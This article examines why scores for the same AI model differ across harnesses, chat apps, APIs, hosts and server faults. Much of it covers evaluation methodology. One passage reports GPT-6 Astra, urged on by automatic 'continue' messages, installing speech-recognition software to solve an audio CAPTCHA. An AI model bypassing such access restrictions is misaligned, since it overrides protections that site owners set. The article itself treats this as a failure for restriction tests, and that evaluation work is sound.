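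Small samples widen the disagreement because they hide real differences, as in Vats and Golev's study, and inflate the largest difference in a big table. A study of five models in three harnesses contains 15 comparisons between two harnesses running the same model. If all the harnesses were equally good and each difference had a standard error of 7 points, the largest of the 15 would still typically be about 14 points. Chance couldn't easily produce Starace's 28 points, but it could account for many of the smaller gaps that people quote.

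Together, the studies suggest that a defective or badly connected harness can lower a model's score by tens of points. Scores usually differ less between competent harnesses, often by under 10 points, although Claude's results on PolyWorkBench may be an exception.

### One harness for all, or the best for each

In the invented example, four reasonable rules lead to different winners. Model A wins by 14 points if the tester uses Harness X for both models, and by 4 points if the tester averages each model's scores across the two harnesses. Model B wins by 6 points if the tester uses Harness Y for both models or gives each model its best harness.

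A fixed harness makes a comparison easy to repeat and prevents a company from winning through extra engineering. Engineering alone can raise a score considerably. Zhang and colleagues cite a system that automatically rewrote a harness and raised GPT-5.4's score on Terminal-Bench 2 from 69.7% to 77.0%. If only one company did this before a comparison, its customers could mistake the gain for a better model. ARC Prize also believes that an artificial general intelligence should be able to solve its games through a minimal interface.

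Even a fixed harness may favour some models. OpenHands gives every model the same editing tool, and Kimi K3 lost 48 runs because it kept using that tool incorrectly. The Decoder reports that ARC Prize defended its standard settings as the fair choice because they include no provider-specific features. The dispute was partly about whether ARC Prize had accessed OpenAI's model through an older type of API that lacked important features, which would have made the conditions less equal than they seemed.

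Testing each model with its best harness gives a better idea of what customers can get, and it doesn't penalise a model for an unfamiliar tool. But it risks tuning the harness to the test, and nobody knows how hard each tester looked for the best one. A company may try fifty versions for its own model and one for a competitor's.

Testers can avoid choosing a single harness by running several models in several harnesses. Zhang and colleagues recommend using at least two of each and reporting how often the ranking changes. Their grid of 1,800 attempts cost $216. ARC-AGI-3 is much more expensive, at $17,000 to $50,000 for each GPT-6 Astra run, but ARC Prize has decided to publish both standard and adapted scores, labeled as such.

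Zhang and colleagues also want every benchmark submission to include a "harness card" listing the tools, time and step limits, method of shortening the history, retry rules, checks, logs and permissions. Without this information, they argue, readers should treat rankings of agents on long tasks as incomplete and potentially misleading. Disclosure takes little effort and makes errors easier to find. For example, OpenAI could trace GPT-5.6 Sol's low score to two settings because it could examine how ARC Prize's harness worked.

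Readers can't use a harness card to correct a score, because they can't tell from a list of settings how many points each one is worth, and the studies show that this varies by model and task. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that disclosure may not stop a company from choosing the harness that makes its model look best. The case for mandatory disclosure is strong, but readers would still need results from more than one harness.

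### Finding a model's upper limit

Safety tests have to find the most a model can do, so the best harness suits them better than a fixed one. An evaluator who ran GPT-6 Astra only in ARC Prize's standard harness at low effort would have measured 17.5% and missed that the same model can score 98%.

METR's comparison is an example of careful elicitation. METR hasn't optimised its usual harnesses for any model family, so it periodically checks whether a company's own product does better. It also tells the agent how many tokens remain, repeats requests that time out, examines suspicious failures, corrects technical faults and tries a larger budget. A scanner and then a person look for runs in which the model cheated, since cheating would make the model seem more capable than it is. METR used the ReAct harness for Claude Opus 4.5 and Triframe for GPT-5, and preliminary measurements suggest that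 each model did better with its harness than with the other.

Even this gives only a lower limit, since METR knows of changes to the commercial harnesses that might raise the score. Evaluators can reduce the risk of an underestimate by trying several very different harnesses and improving them until the score stops rising. They should then test the best setup on new tasks to check that its score wasn't due to luck.

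A harness can also change whether a model bypasses a restriction. Li, Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a task that led to a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep automated programs out of a website. In PI, DeepSeek Harness and openJiuwen, the model stopped and output a request for the user to complete it. PI and DeepSeek Harness ended the run there, with a score of zero. openJiuwen automatically sent the model a message telling it to continue the original task. After the second such message, the model installed speech-recognition software, solved the audio version of the CAPTCHA and got full marks. A capability test should count this as a success, but a test of whether the model respects restrictions should count it as a failure and record the message that came before it.

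## Chat app, API and coding agent: the same model by different routes

Researchers who compare harnesses can usually choose them and read their code, but people who use a chat app or a commercial coding agent get the company's harness, often can't see all of it, and may not even get the same model in both. On 6 August 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT's ordinary chats but not in Work or Codex. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the new version as optimised for everyday chats and mentions further training, so the two versions probably had different weights under the same name.

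### What the products change

| | Chat app | API | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions | The company's system prompt | Usually none | Long instructions for software work |
| Reasoning effort | A menu or slider, sometimes raised automatically | A setting in each request | The product's default, unless the user changes it |
| Tools | Web search, code and plugins | Only those the request includes | Files, commands and often web search |
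| Earlier work | Memories and the current conversation | Only what the request supplies | Files in the working folder |
| Usage limits | Messages per week or month | Timeouts and a charge per token | An allowance that long tasks use up faster |

Anthropic and OpenAI publish some of the instructions their products give the models. Claude's apps start every conversation with a system prompt that doesn't apply to the API, according to Anthropic's *System prompts*. For current models, Anthropic publishes one version, which some chats use when web search is off, but not the versions used when it is on. OpenAI's *Model guidance* includes a full set of Codex instructions, but researchers who want to imitate ChatGPT have to use circulating copies of its instructions, which may be incomplete or out of date.

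In ChatGPT, changing the effort setting can also change the model. When a user picks "GPT-6", GPT-6 Sol answers at every level from Instant to Extra High, but GPT-6 Astra answers at Pro, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra is available in Work and Codex, but Pro in ordinary chats still uses GPT-6 Astra.

ChatGPT can automatically add extra reasoning when Business customers select Instant. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits* explains how to manage this behaviour but not what triggers it. Effort labels also don't match between products. In *Chatgpt GPT 5.5 heavy thinking vs Codex GPT 5.5 xhigh*, a user quotes OpenAI's support staff as saying that these two settings aren't equivalent.

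A chat app may also switch models during a test. Subscribers to the $200 Pro plan who use up their weekly GPT-6 Pro allowance get GPT-5.6 Thinking at medium effort instead. For the lower thinking levels, OpenAI says only that ChatGPT may continue with "another available model".

Safety filters can have a similar effect. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as earlier models' safeguards did, and ChatGPT and Codex offer to retry a prompt on a weaker model. According to the *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), Anthropic's API attaches a category such as "bio" to some refusals, so a tester can count those refusals separately from wrong answers.

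The amount of text a model can work with also depends on the route. Through the API, Claude Fable 5.2 accepts a million tokens of context and can write up to 128,000 tokens. AI Toolbox's *ChatGPT Context Window and Token Limits by Plan (2026)* reports that in September 2026, ChatGPT Plus subscribers had about 54,000 tokens for instant answers and 256,000 for answers that used reasoning. Those limits are enough for a one-page mathematics problem, but not for a problem that comes with ten long papers.

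Codex looks for instruction files named AGENTS.md in the user's folders and inserts them ahead of the user's prompt. Two testers who run the same version of Codex on the same question can therefore send the model different text if they start it in different folders.

### An audit of seven chat systems

Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) measured the combined effect of such differences in their paper *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*. Between March and May 2026, they put the same questions to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the web app and the API, five times each. They turned off memory, disabled tools where they could, opened a new chat for every question and submitted each question by both routes within seconds. They graded all the answers with the same software.

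Scores averaged 3.4 points higher through the API than in the app (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 5.6). All seven systems did worse in the app, by 1.9 to 4.6 points. But the 3.4-point average includes an 11.9-point gap on a test of sycophancy, which measures how often a model sides with whoever is telling the story. On the six tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the gap averaged only about 2.1 points.

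The route also changed some rankings. On WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 by 92.4% to 87.3% through the API, but Haiku led by 89.0% to 88.3% in the app. Rank correlations between the two routes averaged 0.52 across the nine tests. The correlation was 0.96 on a test where scores ranged from about 12% to 63%, and 0.11 on one where all the systems scored between about 92% and 96%. Most of the ranking changes were probably between systems that were nearly equal.

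GPT-5.4 Thinking had the largest gap between API and app scores on any of the six general tests. It scored 94.0% on WinoGrande through the API and 75.0% in the app, where two runs on the same question agreed only 77.5% of the time. This could happen if the app handled some requests differently from others, but Wang and colleagues found no significant effect of account or request assignment, and couldn't inspect the app further.

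Adding circulated copies of the apps' system prompts to API requests made the answers about as inconsistent as the apps' answers, but hardly changed the accuracy gap. Changing the temperature had no significant effect. The system prompts may therefore explain why the apps are less consistent, but probably not why they are less accurate.

The app and the API may also have run different weights, because the researchers could match models only by their public names. For GPT-5.3 Instant, however, they used an API name ending in "chat-latest". A developer's post about the previous version, *Gpt-5.2-chat-latest vs. gpt-5.2*, describes the model with that ending as the one that runs in ChatGPT. GPT-5.3 Instant still scored 2.4 points lower in the app than through the API, so different weights may not be the whole explanation.

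These results don't show that chat apps are worse for hard work, because most of the questions were easy for current models and the researchers had switched off the search and code tools that might help most on a hard problem. The direction of the difference also varies. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) measured harmful behaviour in long conversations and found nearly twice as much from ChatGPT-4o through the API as in the app. With ChatGPT-5, the app did slightly worse.

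### GPT-5 Pro on the web and through the API

The clearest comparison on hard problems is GPT-5 Pro's pair of runs on the first version of FrontierMath Tier 4. Epoch AI first typed the 48 problems into the web app, which had web search and code execution, because the model had no API yet. When the API became available, it repeated the test in its usual harness. The model solved six problems each time and eight in all:

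| | Solved through the API | Not solved through the API |
|---|---|---|
| **Solved in the web app** | 4 | 2 |
| **Not solved in the web app** | 2 | 40 |

One explanation is that the route didn't matter. If GPT-5 Pro had a 75% chance of solving each of eight problems by either route, it would on average solve six per run, with 4.5 solved in both runs and three in only one. This is close to the actual result.

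Another explanation is that the route mattered a lot. The model might always solve four of the problems, two more whenever it has the web app's tools, and two others whenever it has Epoch AI's harness. This would produce the same table, and one run per route isn't enough to tell the two explanations apart.

Even one more run by each route would help distinguish the effect of the route from luck. Two web runs should solve the same six problems if the route determines which ones the model solves, but should differ about as much as a web run and an API run do if the difference is due to luck.

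For a single disputed problem, five new runs by each route would be enough to detect an extreme effect. If the model solved it all five times in the app and never through the API, chance alone would produce a split that lopsided one time in 126. The original runs shouldn't count towards the five, because they are the reason for suspecting that problem. Smaller effects would take far more runs to detect, such as about 55 by each route to tell a 75% success rate from a 50% one.

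The total score is easier to study because it uses all 48 problems. With *K* runs by each route, the standard error of the difference between the two average scores is

SE = √(2W/(48K))

where *W* is the run-to-run variation, estimated earlier at 0.042. One run by each route gives a standard error of 4.2 points. The two equal scores are therefore compatible with an advantage of about 8 points for either route. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of *d*, a tester needs

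K = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2W/(48d²)

| True difference between routes | Runs needed by each route |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 2 |
| 5 points | 6 |
| 3.4 points (the average gap in the audit) | 12 |
| 2 points (about one problem) | 35 |

These numbers are rough, since the estimate of *W* is based on only four problems and assumes the route had no effect on them. They also apply only to these 48 problems. A claim about research mathematics in general would need more problems and more runs.

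Usage limits make such a test slow in a chat app. Twelve runs of 48 problems take 576 messages. OpenAI allows 50 Pro messages a week on its Business Premium plan, so one subscriber would need about 12 weeks, and OpenAI might well change the product in that time.

### GPT-5.2 Pro's record

In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 31% on the same test (15 of 48 problems), while GPT-5.2 at xhigh effort scored 17% (8 of 48). The 14-point gap may not come from Pro mode alone, because the access channel also changed. Epoch AI ran Pro by hand on the ChatGPT website after API requests kept timing out in its harness.

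If *x* is the score that Pro would have had through a working API, the gap divides into

31 − 17 = (31 − x) + (x − 17)

The first part is the effect of moving Pro from the API to the website, and the second is the effect of replacing GPT-5.2 with Pro in the same harness. Without *x*, either effect could in principle account for all 14 points. Counting the timeouts as failures would not have solved this, because *x* would then have partly measured the reliability of the connection. Running the standard GPT-5.2 on the website would have helped by showing how much the website adds for that model.

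Luck is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Pro solved 15 of the 17 problems that any model had ever solved, so GPT-5.2 can have solved at most two that Pro missed. The problems that only one of them solved therefore split between 7–0 and 9–2 in Pro's favor. Two equally good systems would produce a split at least that uneven 1.6% to 6.5% of the time, depending on the exact split.

GPT-5 Pro's equal scores in the earlier result make a 14-point advantage for the website unlikely, at least for that model. If the website's effect on GPT-5.2 Pro was similar, Pro mode probably accounts for a good part of the gap, though this is a guess about one model based on another.

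### Coding agents on problems that aren't about code

A coding agent should help most when a program can do part of the work. The agent can search for a counterexample, test a formula numerically, or calculate small cases before the model tries to prove a general statement. It can also save partial results in files, so the model can return to them after the harness shortens the conversation. Many chat apps can run code too, so the agent's main advantage is on problems that take hours and many rounds of work.

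*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes several cases that support this. Liu, a mathematician at Stanford, helped build two systems for proving theorems. In Rethlas, one agent writes a proof and another checks it without seeing how the first arrived at it. Danus coordinates several Rethlas agents running in Codex and stores each result that passes the check so that the other agents can use it.

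| Problem | Chat app | Mathematical agent |
|---|---|---|
| Are the roots of certain matroid polynomials always real? | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra: unfinished after two prompts | Rethlas with GPT-5.6 Sol: counterexample in 5 hours |
| A question about algebraic groups | GPT-5.5 Pro: wrong proof | Rethlas with GPT-5.5: proof in 44 minutes, with one faulty citation |
| Constructing "tangent classes" for matroids | GPT-5.5 Pro: no progress | Rethlas: three failed runs; Danus: solved in about five days |

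Matroids are structures that generalise linear algebra's idea of independence. On the last problem, Danus proved 3,157 small results, and the final proof needed 499 of them. A collection that size would be hard to manage in a single conversation. The second case is also striking because the agent used the standard GPT-5.5, while the chat app used Pro.

These cases are weaker evidence about ordinary coding agents because Rethlas and Danus add a separate checker, a search engine for published theorems and instructions written for mathematics. Liu also chose the cases, and the runs lasted from 44 minutes to several days, so extra computing may explain part of the success. In another case, Codex's general tools weren't enough. Twelve rounds of review with Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra in Codex found no error in a number theory paper, but OSVerify, a proof-checking agent that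 Liu also presents, found one using the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

The instructions in a coding agent may even hinder the model on mathematical proofs. The Codex instructions that OpenAI published for GPT-5.3-Codex tell the model to deliver working code, make reasonable assumptions when details are missing, and keep its final message very concise. A wrong assumption about a file name is easy for a programmer to correct, but an unproved assumption can ruin a proof. The instructions also tell the model to stop if it keeps rereading or editing the same files without clear progress, although a mathematician may reread an argument many times before finding the mistake.

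Another rule requires the model to mark every item in its plan as done, blocked or cancelled before it finishes. This helps prevent half-finished software, which is sensible, but in research the first plan is often wrong, as it was in METR's Claude Code run. Codex also tends to work as if a user can reply. OpenAI advises testers to ask for more autonomy or a "non-interactive" mode, so a score from the default settings may be too low.

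One instruction about style measurably lowered performance on coding. In April 2026, Anthropic told Claude Code to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 unless a task needed more. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes a 3% drop on one evaluation, for both Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, to such an instruction. A limit like this could easily hurt a long proof more, but Anthropic doesn't report a test of that.

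Few studies from 2026 test one model in both a chat app and an ordinary coding agent on mathematics, science or writing. Most compare agents with each other. For example, *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) had Claude Code and Codex recalculate the results of 54 papers, three times each. Claude Code, with Opus 4.6, got 93.4% of the tasks right, and Codex, with GPT-5.3-Codex, gave no answer on 17.8% of them. *Paper Reconstruction Evaluation* (2026) had coding agents write scientific papers, and found an average of 10.2 hallucinations per paper with GPT-5 in Codex and 3.0 with GPT-5.4. Neither study shows whether the same model would have done better in a chat app.

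A useful test would run one set of weights through both routes on the same problems, with equal budgets, several repeats and graders who don't know which route produced each answer. Support staff advised the GPT-5.5 user to choose ChatGPT for strategy and long documents and Codex for code. That advice is plausible but untested.

### Products that change without a new name

People have complained that models have become worse almost since ChatGPT launched. In 2023, OpenAI replied that models in the API were "static" and didn't change without notice. Willison (2023) pointed out that this reply didn't mention ChatGPT.

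In an online discussion in February 2026, an OpenAI employee said that the company doesn't change a model's weights or behaviour in the API after release, apart from bugs, tiny numerical differences and names such as "latest" that are meant to move to newer versions. In ChatGPT and Codex, the employee said, OpenAI may change the tools, the system prompt or the default thinking time, or test a change on some users first, and it doesn't log every small change. The employee denied that OpenAI lowers quality at busy times or deliberately makes models worse after launch.

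The same employee confirmed two changes that users had noticed. OpenAI had shortened ChatGPT's default thinking time because people complained about waiting. It had also reduced the longer "Extended" setting by mistake, and restored it after users pointed this out.

A larger change came on 16 October 2026, when OpenAI gave GPT-6 Pro in ChatGPT several agents that can work on parts of a task in parallel, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). The name stayed the same, so GPT-6 Pro scores from September and November may come from quite different systems.

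Even an API can change in small ways. In November 2026, Anthropic listed three existing models, including Claude Opus 4.7, whose output carries a text watermark. Such watermarks usually work by slightly changing which tokens the software picks. This probably affects scores only a little, but testers comparing old and new results should know about it.

The best-documented case of user complaints proving right is Claude Code in spring 2026. Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes, none of which affected the API. On 4 March, it lowered the default effort from high to medium to reduce delays, then reversed this on 7 April. On 26 March, it introduced a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour, but the change cleared it at every turn. The model kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, much as GPT-5.6 Sol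 later did in ARC Prize's harness. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April. The last change was the limit on answer length.

The three changes affected different users at different times, and Anthropic's own tests didn't reproduce the problems at first. So when a company can't confirm a complaint, that is weak evidence that nothing is wrong, especially if its staff use a different build of the product.

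Other reports remain unconfirmed. In *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?*, from February 2026, a user who had selected GPT-5.3-Codex posted a server response that listed GPT-5.2 as the model. This is better evidence than an impression, but it comes from only one user. The OpenAI employee who said the company doesn't redirect requests was referring to the API and models that users select in ChatGPT, and didn't mention Codex.

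In June, subscribers who had selected GPT-5.5 Pro reported better answers and much longer waits, with tasks that used to take ten minutes taking over an hour. Digital Today reports speculation that OpenAI was secretly testing GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 was in use by July, which fits the speculation, but longer reasoning or a change to the harness could also explain the better answers and longer waits.

Repeating a fixed set of questions every week would detect large changes much more reliably than relying on memory. Wang and colleagues released their audit software for this purpose. But outsiders may not be free to use it, because providers' terms can restrict automated access to chat apps, and OpenAI's business terms prohibit extracting data automatically.

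## Hosts, servers and faults that change scores

Calling a model through an API avoids the hidden instructions and automatic switches of a chat app, but the request still passes through several companies' software. The tester's program formats the request for the API and sends it either to a host, the company that runs the model, or to a reseller that forwards it to a host. A setting or fault at any of these steps can change the score, even if every host uses the same weights.

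### From the tester's program to the hardware

Nearly every host accepts requests in OpenAI's Chat Completions format, so a tester can reach most models with one program, but using that format may lower the score. Epoch AI cites figures from two developers. OpenAI reports results up to 3% better on SWE-bench Verified through its newer Responses API. MiniMax reports a 23-point difference between its own API and Chat Completions on tau-bench, where the model under test serves a customer played by a second model. Both companies have an interest in promoting their own interfaces, but a large effect is plausible in a long conversation if one format drops the model's earlier reasoning, since a similar loss greatly lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3.

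Resellers such as OpenRouter offer many hosts through a single interface, which adds another layer where faults can occur. When Epoch AI ran OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on Amazon's Bedrock service through OpenRouter, the effort setting didn't reach Bedrock correctly, and the model performed the same at all three effort levels. A tester who used only this route would have concluded that extra reasoning doesn't help gpt-oss.

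The host then applies a chat template, which marks where each message begins and ends in the format the model was trained on. An outdated template gives the model input in a format it wasn't trained on, and the host can also spoil a correct tool call by misreading the model's output. Moonshot AI's own servers ran thousands of tool calls for its open model Kimi K2 without one malformed request, according to vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*. The post describes a good deal of debugging in an attempt to match that record with vLLM, a widely used program for serving models.

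Hosts also choose how precisely to store the weights. The 27 billion weights of the open model Qwen3.8-27B take up 54 gigabytes at 16 bits each but only 13.5 at 4 bits, so the host needs less hardware at the lower precision. Rounding the weights slightly changes the probability of each possible next token. When two tokens are nearly tied, this can change which one the software picks, and the rest of the answer builds on that choice. The way a host splits a model across several chips also has a measurable effect, though Epoch AI calls it small.

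### Open models on many hosts

Epoch AI considers the host the largest source of variation in this chain, especially for open models, which any company can serve. To measure the effect, it ran five open models from 2025 on GPQA Diamond and changed only the host. It averaged four runs for each host, retried failed requests up to three times, and counted the answer as wrong if the request still failed. OpenRouter paid for the requests on its platform, and Epoch AI kept editorial control.

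Scores differed between hosts for all five models. Some hosts refused requests because they had received too many, which lowered their scores substantially. Others returned empty answers, or cut answers off before the limit Epoch AI had set. Three hosts had lower output limits than they advertised. gpt-oss-120b needs more than 32,000 tokens for some of these questions, so Epoch AI excluded hosts that didn't allow that many. A few requests ran past the ten-minute time limit, and occasionally a model repeated part of its answer until it ran out of tokens.

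Hosts served GLM-4.6, which was new at the time, noticeably less well than they served Qwen3, an established model. The software that runs a new model usually has bugs that developers and hosts fix over time, but testers want to publish results soon after release. The first independent scores for an open model are therefore likely to be too low, and an early ranking may place it below older models that it would beat on a properly configured server.

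Small differences between hosts mean little on a test of this size. The open model mentioned earlier, gpt-oss, scored between 74% and 80% with different prompts and temperatures, and repeated runs with one setup varied about as much. When the connection works properly, scores on this test are usually reproducible. Epoch AI also compared published scores for eight leading models with its own runs and found no significant difference for any model. The largest gap was 2.8 points, so the ten-point gap for Claude 3.5 Sonnet described earlier seems unusual.

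Testers can check a host against the developer's own API, but they may not want to send private problems there. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* presents a free test kit, which Moonshot released with Kimi K2.6, that lets users compare a host's results with official scores instead. For example, the model should average 98.4% on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, over 32 attempts with up to 98,304 output tokens each. A host that limits output to 32,000 tokens might miss that score even if its copy of the weights has no fault.

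### Memory on the test machine

An agent's score can also depend on how much memory and processing power it has for running commands. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic tested one Claude model in one harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0, an earlier version of the command-line test discussed above. It used six resource settings, from exactly the memory and processing power recommended for each task to no limit. The model's success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than under the strictest setting, a difference that chance would produce less than 1% of the time.

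Each task runs in a container, a sealed-off environment with a guaranteed amount of memory and a hard limit on how much it can use. If the container exceeds the limit even briefly, the system shuts it down. Suppose the limit is 2 gigabytes and the agent has already written a correct program. If its final tests need 2.1 gigabytes for a second, the system stops the container and the run fails. With a limit of 6 gigabytes, the same run would succeed.

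Avoided crashes explain only part of the gain. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% of tasks under the strictest limit to 2.1% when the limit was three times as high, but the success rate hardly changed, because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. Between that point and no limit, errors fell by another 1.6 points while successes rose by almost 4, so avoided crashes can account for at most 1.6 points of that rise. Anthropic attributes the rest to approaches that the agent can use only with more memory, such as installing large software packages.

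On one task that involves fitting a statistical model, some AI models start by installing a standard set of data-science packages. Under a tight memory limit, the container runs out of memory before they write any solution code. Other models code the mathematics themselves and need much less memory. Two models tested on identical machines can therefore swap ranks when both machines get more memory, which is another interaction effect.

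Anthropic advises being sceptical of leads of less than 3 percentage points on agent tests until the testers have documented and matched their setups. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but how much the setup matters depends on the test. On SWE-bench, five times the memory raised scores by only 1.54 points. Anthropic also noticed that pass rates seemed to vary with the time of day, probably because busy servers respond more slowly, but it hasn't measured this.

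### Faults in the companies' own servers

Developers also make mistakes when they serve their own models. In August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had become worse. In *A postmortem of three recent issues*, Anthropic traces the decline to three server faults. These faults affected API customers, whereas Anthropic says the product changes behind the Claude Code complaints of spring 2026 did not affect the API.

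The first fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests at first, but a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic raised this to 16% in the worst hour of 31 August. The second fault occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that didn't belong, so Thai characters might appear in an English answer.

The third came from number precision. Parts of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, so they sometimes gave different results for which token was most likely, and the software then dropped that token. Anthropic had worked around the problem in December 2024. In August 2025 its engineers removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the cause. Removing it exposed a deeper bug in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens. This bug appeared only with certain model configurations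 and certain numbers of requests processed together, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

Anthropic's own evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A fault that affects 0.8% of requests is also hard to see, because a run of GPQA Diamond would lose at most one or two of its 198 questions on average. An agent that makes 100 calls is more exposed. If each call had an independent 0.8% chance of going wrong, 55% of runs would contain at least one bad call. The calls were not independent, however, because a user whose request reached the wrong server was likely to return to it. The fault therefore affected fewer runs but caused more bad calls in each.

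OpenAI investigated similar complaints about Codex in autumn 2025. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo and the Codex team, 2025) reports no single large cause. The team removed some older hardware that did slightly worse in tests. They also found a bug in how the software picked tokens, which made the model switch languages mid-answer in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Two extra line breaks in the hidden description of the tools were harmless.

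In a comparable case from 2026, users of coding agents running GLM-5, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, reported garbled and repetitive output. Zhipu's engineers couldn't reproduce it until they simulated heavy traffic, and even then it appeared in only 3 to 5 of every 10,000 requests, according to *Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"*. A server keeps intermediate results in memory so that it doesn't have to process the same text again. Under load, the software sometimes reused part of that memory before an earlier request had finished with it. A benchmark run on a quiet server would not have revealed the fault. Zhipu added a monitor that stops an answer when it detects signs of corruption, so a tester may now see a failed request instead of a garbled answer.

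In May 2026, OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux announced that the Codex team had fixed two faults that could explain about 48 hours of worse results from GPT-5.5. *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7*, an unsigned article that quotes the announcement, notes that OpenAI never explained what the faults were. Testers who ran GPT-5.5 in Codex on those days can't tell how much the faults affected their scores.

### Testing whether two endpoints serve the same model

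An endpoint is the address at which a host offers a model. Outsiders can't inspect the weights behind it, but they can compare its answers with those from a trusted copy. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect many answers to the same prompts from both sources and count how many positions in each pair of answers contain the same token or character. They then calculate

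distance = (average match within A) + (average match within B) − 2 × (average match between A and B)

In an invented example, two answers from the same endpoint match in 12 positions on average, while answers from different endpoints match in 9. The distance is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. To check whether chance could produce this distance, the tester repeatedly mixes all the answers, splits them into two random groups and recalculates the distance. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a distance of 6 or more, the endpoints probably differ.

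With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test detected alterations such as lower precision and watermarks 77.4% of the time in the median case. It was much worse at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. It could usually detect further training after only 42 small updates to the weights.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints that served Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, and 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model. All of Together AI's endpoints passed. Liang co-founded Together AI, but the paper discloses this, and the published software lets others repeat the test. A difference doesn't prove that an endpoint is worse, because the distance between two endpoints was only moderately related to the difference in their scores on a programming test.

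A host that sends only some requests to a cheaper model is harder to detect. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, points out that honest hosts also differ in temperature, default instructions and other settings, so a test has to tolerate those differences. When its researchers allowed for them, Gao and colleagues' test never detected a host that replaced 10% of answers, given 200 requests. Neither did a rival test, which *DiFR* (2025) describes as comparing each answer from the API with about 100 from a local copy of the model.

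API-TAIL runs the advertised model locally and measures how surprising each returned answer is to it:

z = Σ(s − H)/√(Σσ²)

For each token, *s* is its surprise (the negative logarithm of its probability), *H* is the average surprise under the model's distribution at that point, and *σ²* is the variance. An honest host's settings tend to shift all the answers together, so the method first adjusts the temperature to bring the scores as close to zero overall as possible. It then counts the answers that still score above 3. The table shows how often the method detected simulated hosts that replaced some of Qwen3.8-27B's answers, using 200 ordinary requests.

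| Substitute | 10% replaced | 25% replaced |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B from an outside host | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-27B from its developer | 0% | 7% |

The false alarm rate was below 7% on all 26 honest endpoints in the study. The last two rows both involve the previous Qwen release, but the method usually detected the outside host's version and almost never the developer's. How a host serves a model can evidently affect such a test as much as which model it serves.

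Some APIs also return the logarithms of the token probabilities, which contain much more information than the text. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) shows that these can reveal a single step of further training, but only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter provided them.

Outsiders have no trusted copy of a closed model, but they can still use Gao and colleagues' method to compare two hosts of the same model, or one host's answers in March and June. This would show that something had changed, but not whether the cause was the weights, a setting or a fault. A fault as rare as Anthropic's routing error was at first would affect only one or two answers in 200, too few for such a test to detect.

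### Whether a failed request is a wrong answer

Suppose a test has 50 easy problems, of which a model solves 90%, and 50 hard ones, of which it solves half. Hard problems take longer, and 20 of them run into the host's time limit. The score then depends on what the tester does with those 20:

| Treatment of the 20 failed requests | Score |
|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 60% |
| Leave them out | 75% |
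| Repeat them until they finish | 70% |

Leaving these problems out makes the model look too good because the remaining ones are easier on average. The same bias can affect real tests. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified when it evaluated o3 and o4-mini, because of infrastructure difficulties. If a model solves 70% of the 477, its score on all 500 could be from 66.8% to 71.4%.

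When Epoch AI compared hosts, it counted failed requests as wrong answers because it wanted to measure reliability too. For its regular benchmark results, it normally repeats requests until no errors remain. Repeating requests that failed because of the server makes sense for measuring what the model's weights can do, but someone choosing a service should count the failures that remain after the retries a normal customer would make. First Proof's count of six for ProofCouncil, which lost one submission to API errors, is therefore fair as a score for the whole system but probably too low as a measure of its mathematical ability.

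The cause of a failure isn't always clear. A truncated answer is usually the model's fault if the model repeated itself until it ran out of tokens, but it is the host's fault if the host cut the answer off below its advertised limit. A container may run out of memory because it was given too little or because the agent used it wastefully. Testers should decide how to treat these cases before they see any scores, and apply the same rule to every model. Otherwise they may rerun only the failures that disappoint them, which gives a favourite model extra attempts. They should also publish the number of failed requests so that readers can calculate the highest and lowest scores each model could have had.
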